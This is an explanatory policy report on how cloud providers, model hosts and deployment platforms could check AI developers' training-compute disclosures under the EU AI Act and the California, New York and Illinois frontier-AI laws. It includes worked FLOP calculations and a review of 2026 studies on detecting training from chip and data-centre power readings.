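# Cloud providers, model hosts and deployment platforms as checkers of what AI companies disclose

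## What must AI companies disclose, and why ask an intermediary to check it?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, called developers, to disclose facts such as when a model is released, what the developer has done about its dangers, and whether its training passed a set amount of computing power. Developers supply nearly all of this information themselves, and a regulator who doubts it has few other sources to check.

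The firms a developer does business with are one such place. Many developers rent computers from another company, and many offer their models through a download site or online service that someone else runs. Such a firm can serve as an intermediary between the regulator and the developer by passing on, checking or acting on information about the developer.

### Training, inference and the FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets or changes the weights. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. The same kinds of chip can do both, but a large training run uses thousands of them together for weeks or months, while inference continues for as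 long as the model has users.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. The two totals that matter most in current law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If a developer has 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and a training job keeps them at 40 per cent of that speed, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten days and 10^26 in a little over three months.

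Training compute is a convenient legal trigger because it roughly predicts a model's abilities before anyone has tested them. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point to scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute increases. They also argue that compute is easier to police than data or algorithms. Nobody can buy or run tens of thousands of advanced chips without being noticed, owners can refuse access to them, and their use can be counted. Few companies make the chips or run large enough data centres.

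Using a compute threshold as the trigger has known weaknesses. Algorithms improve, so each year developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse measure of ability. Some specialised models also need little compute. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A compute threshold works best as a filter that picks out a handful of companies for closer questions. In March 2024, when their essay appeared, three or four models had passed 10^25 operations and none had passed 10^26.

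### What developers must disclose

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, which increase with the compute used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language. Its provider must then, among other things, publish a summary of the training content using a fixed template. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the law presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide to put a model in that class, including after an alert from a panel of scientists.

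A developer whose model falls in the systemic-risk class must notify the European Commission's AI Office. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, that duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, run its own evaluations, order corrections, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of global turnover, according to RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

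The three American laws closely resemble one another. California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and the AGORA database of AI laws includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and signed amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

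All three statutes apply to "frontier models", general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer, so a model can pass the threshold months after the original run ends. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a transparency report. If the developer and its affiliates together have yearly revenue above $500 million, the developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of the model. The statutes differ mainly in who receives the reports and how fast.

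| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | From 2028 |

These lists of required facts omit the compute figure, even though compute determines whether a company falls under the law and the company does the counting. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the basic transparency report covers the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with its name, addresses,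 principal owners and contact persons. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same lists, with the disclosure statement due from 1 January 2027 and the risk framework a year later. New York's office may add reporting requirements by regulation, which could include the compute figure.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

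All of these duties fall on the developer, and compliance depends largely on what it reports about itself. The state laws forbid false statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's adherence to its own framework, and they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois also requires audits, which Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. But the auditor examines a company that already accepts that the law covers it. A developer that counts 9 × 10^25 operations where a stricter count would give 1.1 × 10^26 publishes no framework, hires no auditor and may never be noticed by the state. The European regulator has stronger powers to demand information, but it also relies on developers to learn which of them to ask.

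### Three kinds of intermediary

A cloud provider rents out computing hardware. Amazon Web Services, for example, rents it to the AI developer Anthropic. The provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how long.

A model host stores model files for download or runs other companies' models on request. Hugging Face, the best-known host, lets developers upload their weights so that anyone can copy them. A host has the finished model but may have had no part in training it.

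A deployment platform is a service through which users or businesses reach a model. On Amazon Bedrock, a catalogue within Amazon's cloud, businesses can choose among several developers' models and send them questions. One company can therefore be both a cloud provider and the operator of a deployment platform. A platform's operator is well placed to see which models are on offer and how heavily customers use them.

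Research on intermediaries has concentrated on the cloud. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give the fullest account of what cloud firms could do for a regulator. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that only offer ready-made models, though they add that the same methods might help there. It includes companies that train their own models in data centres they own, since a developer could otherwise escape the rules by calling its computing internal. These companies then have a provider's duties, but no outsider is checking them, so the regulator again has only the company's word.

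### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Using private firms to help enforce rules is much older than AI. Heim and colleagues take the idea from research on regulation, in which a regulator makes the rules, a target has to obey them, and a "regulatory intermediary" between the two has some contact with the target that the regulator lacks. Airlines act as intermediaries when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them.

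Banks are the most developed case. Under anti-money-laundering rules, the regulator is a financial authority and the targets are customers who might be moving criminal money. A bank must establish who a customer is before opening an account (a know-your-customer check). It then keeps records of transfers and asks the customer to explain any that look suspicious. If the bank isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can report the matter to the authorities or block the money. The financial authority can therefore supervise the banks and follow up their reports instead of watching every account.

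The same division of labour could suit AI. One cloud provider typically serves several developers, so the regulator has fewer parties to deal with. The provider can also screen customers by how much compute they buy, so nearly all of them would be unaffected. Heim and colleagues add that there are far fewer providers able to host the largest training runs than there are banks.

Cloud providers differ from banks in one way that affects everything they might report. A bank transfer shows the essential facts, which are the sum, the sender and the recipient. An invoice for rented chips shows the sum and the customer but not what the chips were used for, so the provider has to ask the customer or infer it.

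### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues divide a cloud provider's possible work into securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. They offer this scheme as a conceptual model for debate rather than a finished policy. They wrote it with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in mind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the roles do not depend on it.

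Securing means protecting a developer's weights, data and algorithms from theft and attack. Cloud providers already do much of this, with locks and guards at the data centre and with firewalls and access controls on the network. Securing produces no evidence about whether a developer has reported truthfully, so it matters less here than the other roles.

Record keeping means collecting and storing information about customers and their use of the hardware. Providers already do this to bill customers and manage their machines. The records could show a government how compute is spread across the economy and, after an accident, help trace a model to the company that trained it. Keeping a record is separate from reporting it. A provider might hold most records until it receives a warrant or legal demand, while a regulator might require it to report very large training runs without being asked.

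Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what the customer declared with what it did. Heim and colleagues imagine a rule under which developers must notify the government before they train a model above some threshold. A customer rents enough chips to cross it but tells the provider that it is training several smaller models. The provider checks the actual pattern of use and, if it does not match that account, flags the case for investigation. They think occasional spot checks may be enough for lower-risk activities, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They also want providers to report in a common format, since a developer could otherwise hide a large run by dividing it among several providers.

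Enforcing means limiting or cutting off access to the hardware. A provider could refuse to start a very large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or it could slow a suspicious job during an investigation. Heim and colleagues insist on separating enforcement from verification. A provider may have to act on a police tip about something it never checked, and a violation it does find may call for only a report to the regulator.

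### Gathering, checking and vouching

The four roles don't establish how much a regulator may conclude from an intermediary's involvement. Separating three tasks helps answer that, and one example illustrates all three. Suppose a developer tells a state regulator that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

A cloud provider that only gathers information records the chips the developer rented and the hours they ran. If it hands that record to the regulator, the regulator still has to work out whether the developer's claim of 8 × 10^25 operations is plausible. A provider that checks the claim itself needs to know what the developer claimed, and it needs a method for converting chip-hours into operations and someone on staff to judge how large a discrepancy is worth raising.

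Vouching goes a step further than checking, because the provider tells the regulator or the public, under its own name, that the figure is correct. The Illinois audit requires this kind of statement, since the lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results and the developer must publish a redacted copy. None of the four roles includes vouching. In the scheme of Heim and colleagues, the provider raises an alarm when the numbers don't match but need not say anything when they do. A regulator could easily mistake that silence for certification.

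Checking and vouching differ most when a developer uses more than one provider. If it did part of the training at one cloud, part at another and the later fine-tuning on its own machines, each provider could honestly check its own share and find it in order. But neither could vouch for the total, and it is the total that matters legally.

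## How well can a cloud provider measure the computing power a customer used?

A cloud provider can vouch for the computing a developer did on its chips only if it can measure that computing. Its billing records give the precise number of chips and hours, but they contain much less information about how fully the developer used the chips' capacity.

### The records a provider holds

Heim and colleagues sorted the records into five groups after reading providers' privacy policies and talking to large and small firms. In their scheme, a node is one data-centre computer, which may hold several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

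| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Bill | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
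| Node measurements | Activity of the chips' cores, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

The bill is the strongest of these records because the provider creates it from its own log of which machines it assigned to whom. It can be very detailed for on-demand chips, which providers charge for by the second or hour. It is less informative for reserved chips, because the customer pays for them by the day or month whether or not it uses them. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices usage, so a regulator would have to trust the provider's meter or inspect it.

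Account details are the weakest evidence. A customer may give a false name or address, and a developer that opened accounts under three company names would look like three smaller customers. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company. This would be practical because few customers rent chips on the scale of the largest training runs.

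A customer can also distort measurements of power, traffic and chip activity by changing how its job runs. It might choose a less efficient algorithm or leave memory underused, so that training no longer looks like training. Heim and colleagues point out that this wastes chip time and suggest, without measuring it, that the waste may be too expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars. These changes don't lower the customer's bill, which grows if the job takes longer.

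### From chip-hours to operations

To turn these records into a number of operations, a provider can use the formula that the European Commission (2025) gives developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, H the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and L the length of use in seconds. U is utilisation, the average share of the peak that the chips reach. The provider can take N and L from the bill and H from the manufacturer's data sheet, but it has to measure U or assume a value.

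Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent in practice, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 per cent.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100, which developers have used for many large training runs, can perform close to 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore add about twice as many operations to its count for the same bill.

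Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, based on the bill, from an empirical one, based on measurements. For the theoretical estimate, the provider multiplies the combined peak speed of the chips it assigned to a customer by the time they were available and by an assumed utilisation rate. For the empirical estimate, it reads the chips' performance counters, which record how many instructions each chip has executed. It can also measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory and how much traffic passes between nodes. Without access to the counters, it can use the chips' power draw. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to work, so the provider has to calibrate power against work for each type of chip.

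Billing records and chip counters both give an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Billing records include hours when the chips were idle or running something else. Chip counters exclude idle hours, but they add together every job the customer ran, and the provider cannot know whether all of those operations went into one model.

That limit is weaker if the provider assumes less than full utilisation. If it assumes 35 per cent and the customer's engineers reach 50 per cent, the estimate is too low. Only a calculation that uses full utilisation and the peak speed for the right number format gives a limit the customer cannot have exceeded.

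### A worked example

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. It declares that its largest training run took 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. The chip's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and 60 days is 5,184,000 seconds. The ceiling is therefore:

20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

At a more realistic utilisation of 35 per cent, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25.

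If the customer used 16-bit numbers, the bill is good evidence that it did not pass the American threshold of 10^26 on this cluster, because it would have had to run every chip at about 98 per cent of its peak for the whole 60 days. With 8-bit numbers, each chip's peak doubles, so a utilisation of 49 per cent would be enough. That is high but within the range that Erben and colleagues report. The bill does not show which format the customer used.

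The European threshold is harder to check. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run on the whole cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 17 days. The declared run would have taken about 15 days, which leaves 45 days of rented time unexplained. The customer may have trained four models of the declared size or a single model four times as large, and the bill would have been the same either way. The provider has grounds to ask what the chips did for the rest of the time, but it has no proof that the declaration is false.

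Chip counters might show whether a training run passed 10^25 operations. If they recorded 9.5 × 10^24 operations over the whole rental, no run on this cluster could have passed that threshold. If they recorded 3 × 10^25, the provider would still have to find out whether the customer had trained one model, trained several, or spent part of the time answering users' questions.

The European Commission accepts a developer's estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly declare 9 × 10^24 when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

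The assumed peak speed can change such calculations a great deal. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. This implies a peak of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, which they do not state. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14, the customer would need about 38,000 chips, and with 8-bit numbers, about 19,000. If a regulator used the figure of 60,000 to decide which customers a provider must report, it could miss a customer able to cross the threshold with 40,000 chips.

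### Checking the figure against the model's design

The developer can also estimate its compute from the model's design, without looking at the hardware. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, a typical language model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The customer in the example could explain its 9 × 10^24 operations by saying that it trained a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

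The provider sees neither of those numbers. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require developers to report both a hardware estimate and a design estimate, and compare the two. The provider's records would supply an independent check on the hardware estimate. The design formula is fairly accurate when its inputs are known. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

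This comparison can catch only large discrepancies. The two kinds of estimate can differ by a factor of two when some of the information is missing, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations for a run of 1.8 × 10^25, which would put the run below the European threshold when it was actually above it, and the gap would be too small to count as implausible.

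### Runs split between providers

A developer can keep each provider's figure low by dividing the work between providers, without connecting their clusters. It can train on one provider's chips for ten days, then copy the weights to another provider and continue there. With the cluster in the example, each provider would record about 6 × 10^24 operations, while the total for training the model would be 1.2 × 10^25.

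Heim and colleagues doubt that developers could hide models on a large scale by splitting training across providers. Each generation of leading models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, they argue, a developer hiding the next generation would have to use more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips. This argument is reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but a developer hiding a model only slightly above it needs just two providers. The European threshold is also no longer above the largest models, as the figure for Llama 3.1 shows.

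Providers could partly fix this by reporting the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total. The cluster in the example performs about 6 × 10^23 operations a day at 35 per cent utilisation, so a provider could calculate on the first day that the customer would pass 10^25 within three weeks if it stayed. But this rule would also flag customers who rent a large cluster briefly for ordinary reasons.

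Someone still has to add up each provider's share of the customer's computing. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure way for providers to exchange information about customers, but warn that this could raise problems with commercial secrecy and competition law. A regulator could add up the shares itself if every provider reported to it. Either way, the providers' records have to list the customer under the same name, and a name is among the easiest things for a customer to falsify.

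### Developers with their own data centres

Some of the largest developers rent little or no computing power. Meta mostly supplies its own, and it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a cluster in Memphis that reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. At 35 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The bill is the hardest record to falsify, but for these developers it is an internal document.

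Erben and colleagues describe several substitutes. A regulator could keep a list of large clusters, using companies' announcements (Meta has said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s) and reports that chip sellers would have to make about large sales. It could also use satellite images, although Erben and colleagues suggest keeping these as a last resort for companies under suspicion. With these methods, a regulator might learn roughly how many chips a company has, but not how long the company used them for a particular model.

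A regulator could also estimate computing power from energy use. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which the regulator could convert into hours of chip use. But the developer supplies the energy figure too, so this check would mainly catch careless errors and false figures that are inconsistent with each other.

An auditor working inside the company could see more than a cloud provider can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information, including how a company allocates its computing. An auditor with that access could ask which project used the 45 unexplained days in the example, which a bill does not show. But only the highest of the paper's four levels of assurance would rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and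 colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Which operations count

A provider that measured every operation perfectly would still not have the figure the law requires, because only some operations count towards it. As a general rule, the European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly changes its weights. Its guidelines also cover several harder cases.

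Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the developer must count the operations that generated it, including those for samples it threw away. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100.

The developer can also leave out failed experiments, research that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently, and tests of the finished model. It need not count the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). It can also leave out the work of recalculating results that the computer discarded to save memory. Chip counters include these repeated calculations, so a provider's measurement can be higher than the legal total even when nobody has done anything wrong.

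These rules can decide whether the customer in the example is covered. Suppose the chips performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations in all: 9 × 10^24 in the declared run, 6 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for it, and 2.1 × 10^25 in failed experiments and tests. The declaration of the largest run is accurate, but the legal total includes the synthetic data and comes to 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. To find that out, the provider would need to know what each job was for and whether the developer had published the data.

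Experts disagree about whether to count the computing power used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would prefer to leave out general-purpose synthetic data, because a developer can store it and reuse it for other models, as it can with human-written text. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The developer may also have generated the data with another company's model, on hardware that neither the developer nor its cloud provider can measure.

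Reinforcement learning creates a similar difficulty. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Under the general rule the attempts should count, since they contribute to the model's abilities. If the scoring system is a model, the developer can leave out the operations used to train it. A provider that sees only chip activity would have trouble separating these parts. Producing the attempts also uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions.

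A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The modifying company's cloud provider could measure the compute used for the changes, but would need the original developer's figure to work out the fraction. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. They explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

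### Is training compute still worth measuring?

Measuring training compute is worthwhile only if it reveals something useful about a model. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that it now reveals less than it once did. According to the paper, when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Developers now also improve models through distillation, synthetic data and further training in reasoning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training.

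Part of this objection is about what gets counted, and regulators can answer it by counting more, as the European Commission has done with private synthetic data. The rest is harder to answer, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one can be far more capable than its own training total suggests. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total.

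Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that developers might try to stay under a threshold instead of reducing risk, and that models above it may be no more dangerous than those below. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the concern about gaming the threshold is plausible. It applies to cases like the customer in the worked example, which declared a run of 9 × 10^24.

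Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only meant as a filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that regulators should use compute to identify models for notification and closer testing, update the thresholds, and add other measures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute thresholds imperfect but among the best options available. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, takes a similar view in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It would prefer thresholds based directly on what models can do, but it accepts compute as a useful stand-in until better measures are ready.

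European law already treats the threshold in roughly this way. A developer above it can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues would go further and set the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which in 2025 meant raising it to 10^26. They accept that this approach would fail if developers stopped training larger models and instead kept improving existing ones with little computing power. They saw no sign of this, but wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

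The reply convincingly defends compute as a first filter for the largest models, but it gives no reason to think that a model below the threshold is safe. It also doesn't address the practical problem that newer training methods are harder for cloud providers to measure, as well as harder to interpret. Pre-training needs one large, tightly connected cluster, but a developer can generate synthetic data or practice attempts on smaller groups of chips in different places. Each group may look unremarkable to the firm that rents it out.

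Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Such performance would give a regulator a reason to ask for a cloud provider's records, but it could also mean that the developer had found a more efficient way to train.

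## Can a provider tell what its customer ran without reading the code?

A cloud provider can count the hours a customer's chips ran without knowing what they ran. In the example of the 20,000 rented chips, 45 of the 60 days remained unexplained. Providers normally cannot inspect the code and data that would explain those days, and a customer with trade secrets would not want them to.

A provider can infer the kind of work a customer ran from outside signals such as power draw, a method researchers call workload classification. It has done well in small experiments, but at the scale of a cloud it would produce many false alarms. Alternatively, the customer can prove what it ran while keeping its code, data and weights secret. Such a proof could be far more specific, but it requires the customer's cooperation and, in its most practical form, trust in the company that made the chips.

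### The 95 per cent figure

In 2022, researchers reported a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time, and advocates of cloud oversight have cited the figure as evidence that the method could work. The data came from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 training jobs on Nvidia V100 chips (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022). The jobs used ten well-known families of neural network, and the team labelled each one by hand. They recorded seven readings from each chip, including its power draw, temperature and how busy it was, then invited other researchers to work out from the readings which network each job was training. The team's own best attempt was right 93 per cent of the time.

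Weiss, McDonald and colleagues raised this to just over 95 per cent in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (2022). They did this by dividing each job's whole recording into short windows and summarising the readings in each, whereas earlier attempts had used about a minute of data from each job.

Every labelled job was a training job, so the experiment could not test whether a classifier can tell training from inference, which is the regulator's question. The reported accuracy may also be somewhat too high. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues divided these recordings at random between the set used to build the classifier and the set used to test it, so almost identical recordings of one job could be in both sets.

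### Three places to measure

Training and inference should look different from outside. Inference only runs data forward through the model, while training also runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights, then updates them. Training repeats this cycle thousands of times, and when many chips train one model together, they also pause during each cycle to exchange results.

Three studies in 2026 looked for this pattern at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looked closest to the chip, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Collecting them once a second did not measurably slow the jobs. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, all on single machines with at most eight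 chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

They used these runs to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings. Accuracy falls when a customer disguises its training.

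In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. An inspector who owns such a probe does not have to trust software on the machine. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work, such as sorting numbers and copying memory. For each model, they recorded inference and three types of training.

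The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, whereas always guessing the most common category would have scored 55 per cent. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip spends much of it waiting for memory and draws less power. Accuracy was still close to 95 per cent with a much slower probe that took about 38,000 readings a second.

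The most distant measurement point is the power supply of a whole data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in power use that thousands of chips produce when they work in step. Roughly once a second, power rises while the chips calculate and falls by about 30 per cent while they exchange results. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

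In five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings where inference replaced the main training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method detected only 33 per cent.

However, these power data were simulated. The training part used published measurements of data centres and chips, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had not checked it against real recordings. The main job also used 90 per cent of the AI computing power behind the meter. A cloud provider with many customers in one building might need a separate meter for each large customer, although the method still detected a simulated run that used half the power.

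### New chips and new models

Customers bring models the provider has never seen, and chip makers release new chips every year or two, so a classifier must work on unfamiliar models and chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested this for chips by leaving out each of nine types in turn, building the classifier with data from the other eight, and trying it on the one left out. On undisguised jobs, it made no errors for eight of the nine types. For the B200, the paper gives an accuracy of 99.8 per cent in one place and 99.4 per cent in another.

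The classifier needed examples from a variety of chips to work on unfamiliar ones. A version built from a single consumer chip was often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre chips. The test on unfamiliar chips was easier than it sounds, because many of the same programs had been run on several types of chip. A separate test held back one kind of job at a time, and accuracy on the unfamiliar job averaged 97.6 per cent.

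The 97 per cent that Gargiulo and Kulp report is for models their classifier had not seen. But all their recordings came from one H200 chip, so they could not test whether the classifier would work on another type of chip, or even on a second H200. Kimpson and colleagues, who used a simulation instead of hardware, changed the length of the recordings, the speed of the training rhythm and the noise in the meter, and their classifiers still separated training from inference perfectly. Those results are encouraging, but they all came from the same simulation.

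A larger gap is scale, because the biggest real machine in any of these experiments had eight chips, while a training run near the legal thresholds may use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise because their chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, and the simulated data-centre results depend on the same idea, but none of the three studies tested it on a real cluster.

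### Innocent work that looks like training

A provider also needs to know which customers a classifier is likely to flag wrongly. Neither of the two studies with real measurements breaks down its false alarms by type of work, but Rahman and Tajdari examined a simpler test, which compares how much arithmetic a job does with how much data it moves to and from memory. On this test, 101 of 286 inference set-ups on an H100 fell within the range typical of training, including image recognition in large batches and language models processing long prompts.

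Prompts cause this overlap because a language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip busy with arithmetic, much as the forward pass of training does. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that stage waiting for data from memory. The nine-reading classifier also uses changes over time, which should help it distinguish prompt processing from training.

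In the experiment with the current probe, all the inference was prompt processing, the stage of inference that most resembles training. The classifier did well on that stage, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test it on answer generation, which is a large part of what a chatbot's chips do.

The data-centre method has a more obvious weakness, because it identifies training by a rhythm that other work can share. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and the oscillation of a chip's power controller, which the team had also observed on a real chip. They tried three classifiers, each set to give false alarms on only 1 per cent of ordinary inference, but all three labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of every load as training.

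They add that bulk evaluation, in which a developer tests a model on a large set of questions, may have a similar rhythm. A developer that tested its model thoroughly for dangers could therefore trigger an alarm for undeclared training.

### Why rare cases produce many false alarms

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if reportable jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, and the law requires developers to report 20 of them. A classifier flags 95 per cent of the reportable jobs (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of the others (its specificity). It would flag 19 of the 20 reportable jobs and 499 of the other 9,980, so only about one flag in 27 would be correct.

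The result depends mostly on specificity. At a specificity of 99.9 per cent, the classifier still flags 19 reportable jobs but raises only about 10 false alarms, so about two in three flags are correct. The table also includes the rates from two of the 2026 studies.

| Rates used | Reportable jobs flagged | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 19 | 499 | 4% |
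| Rahman and Tajdari: 98.9% and 96.94% | 20 | 305 | 6% |
| Kimpson and colleagues: 96% and 99% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 19 | 10 | 66% |

The middle rows are optimistic illustrations. Both studies measured errors on short recordings, not whole jobs, and both looked for training of any size. Many of a provider's 9,980 other jobs would be training runs too small to report, and even a perfect training detector would flag them.

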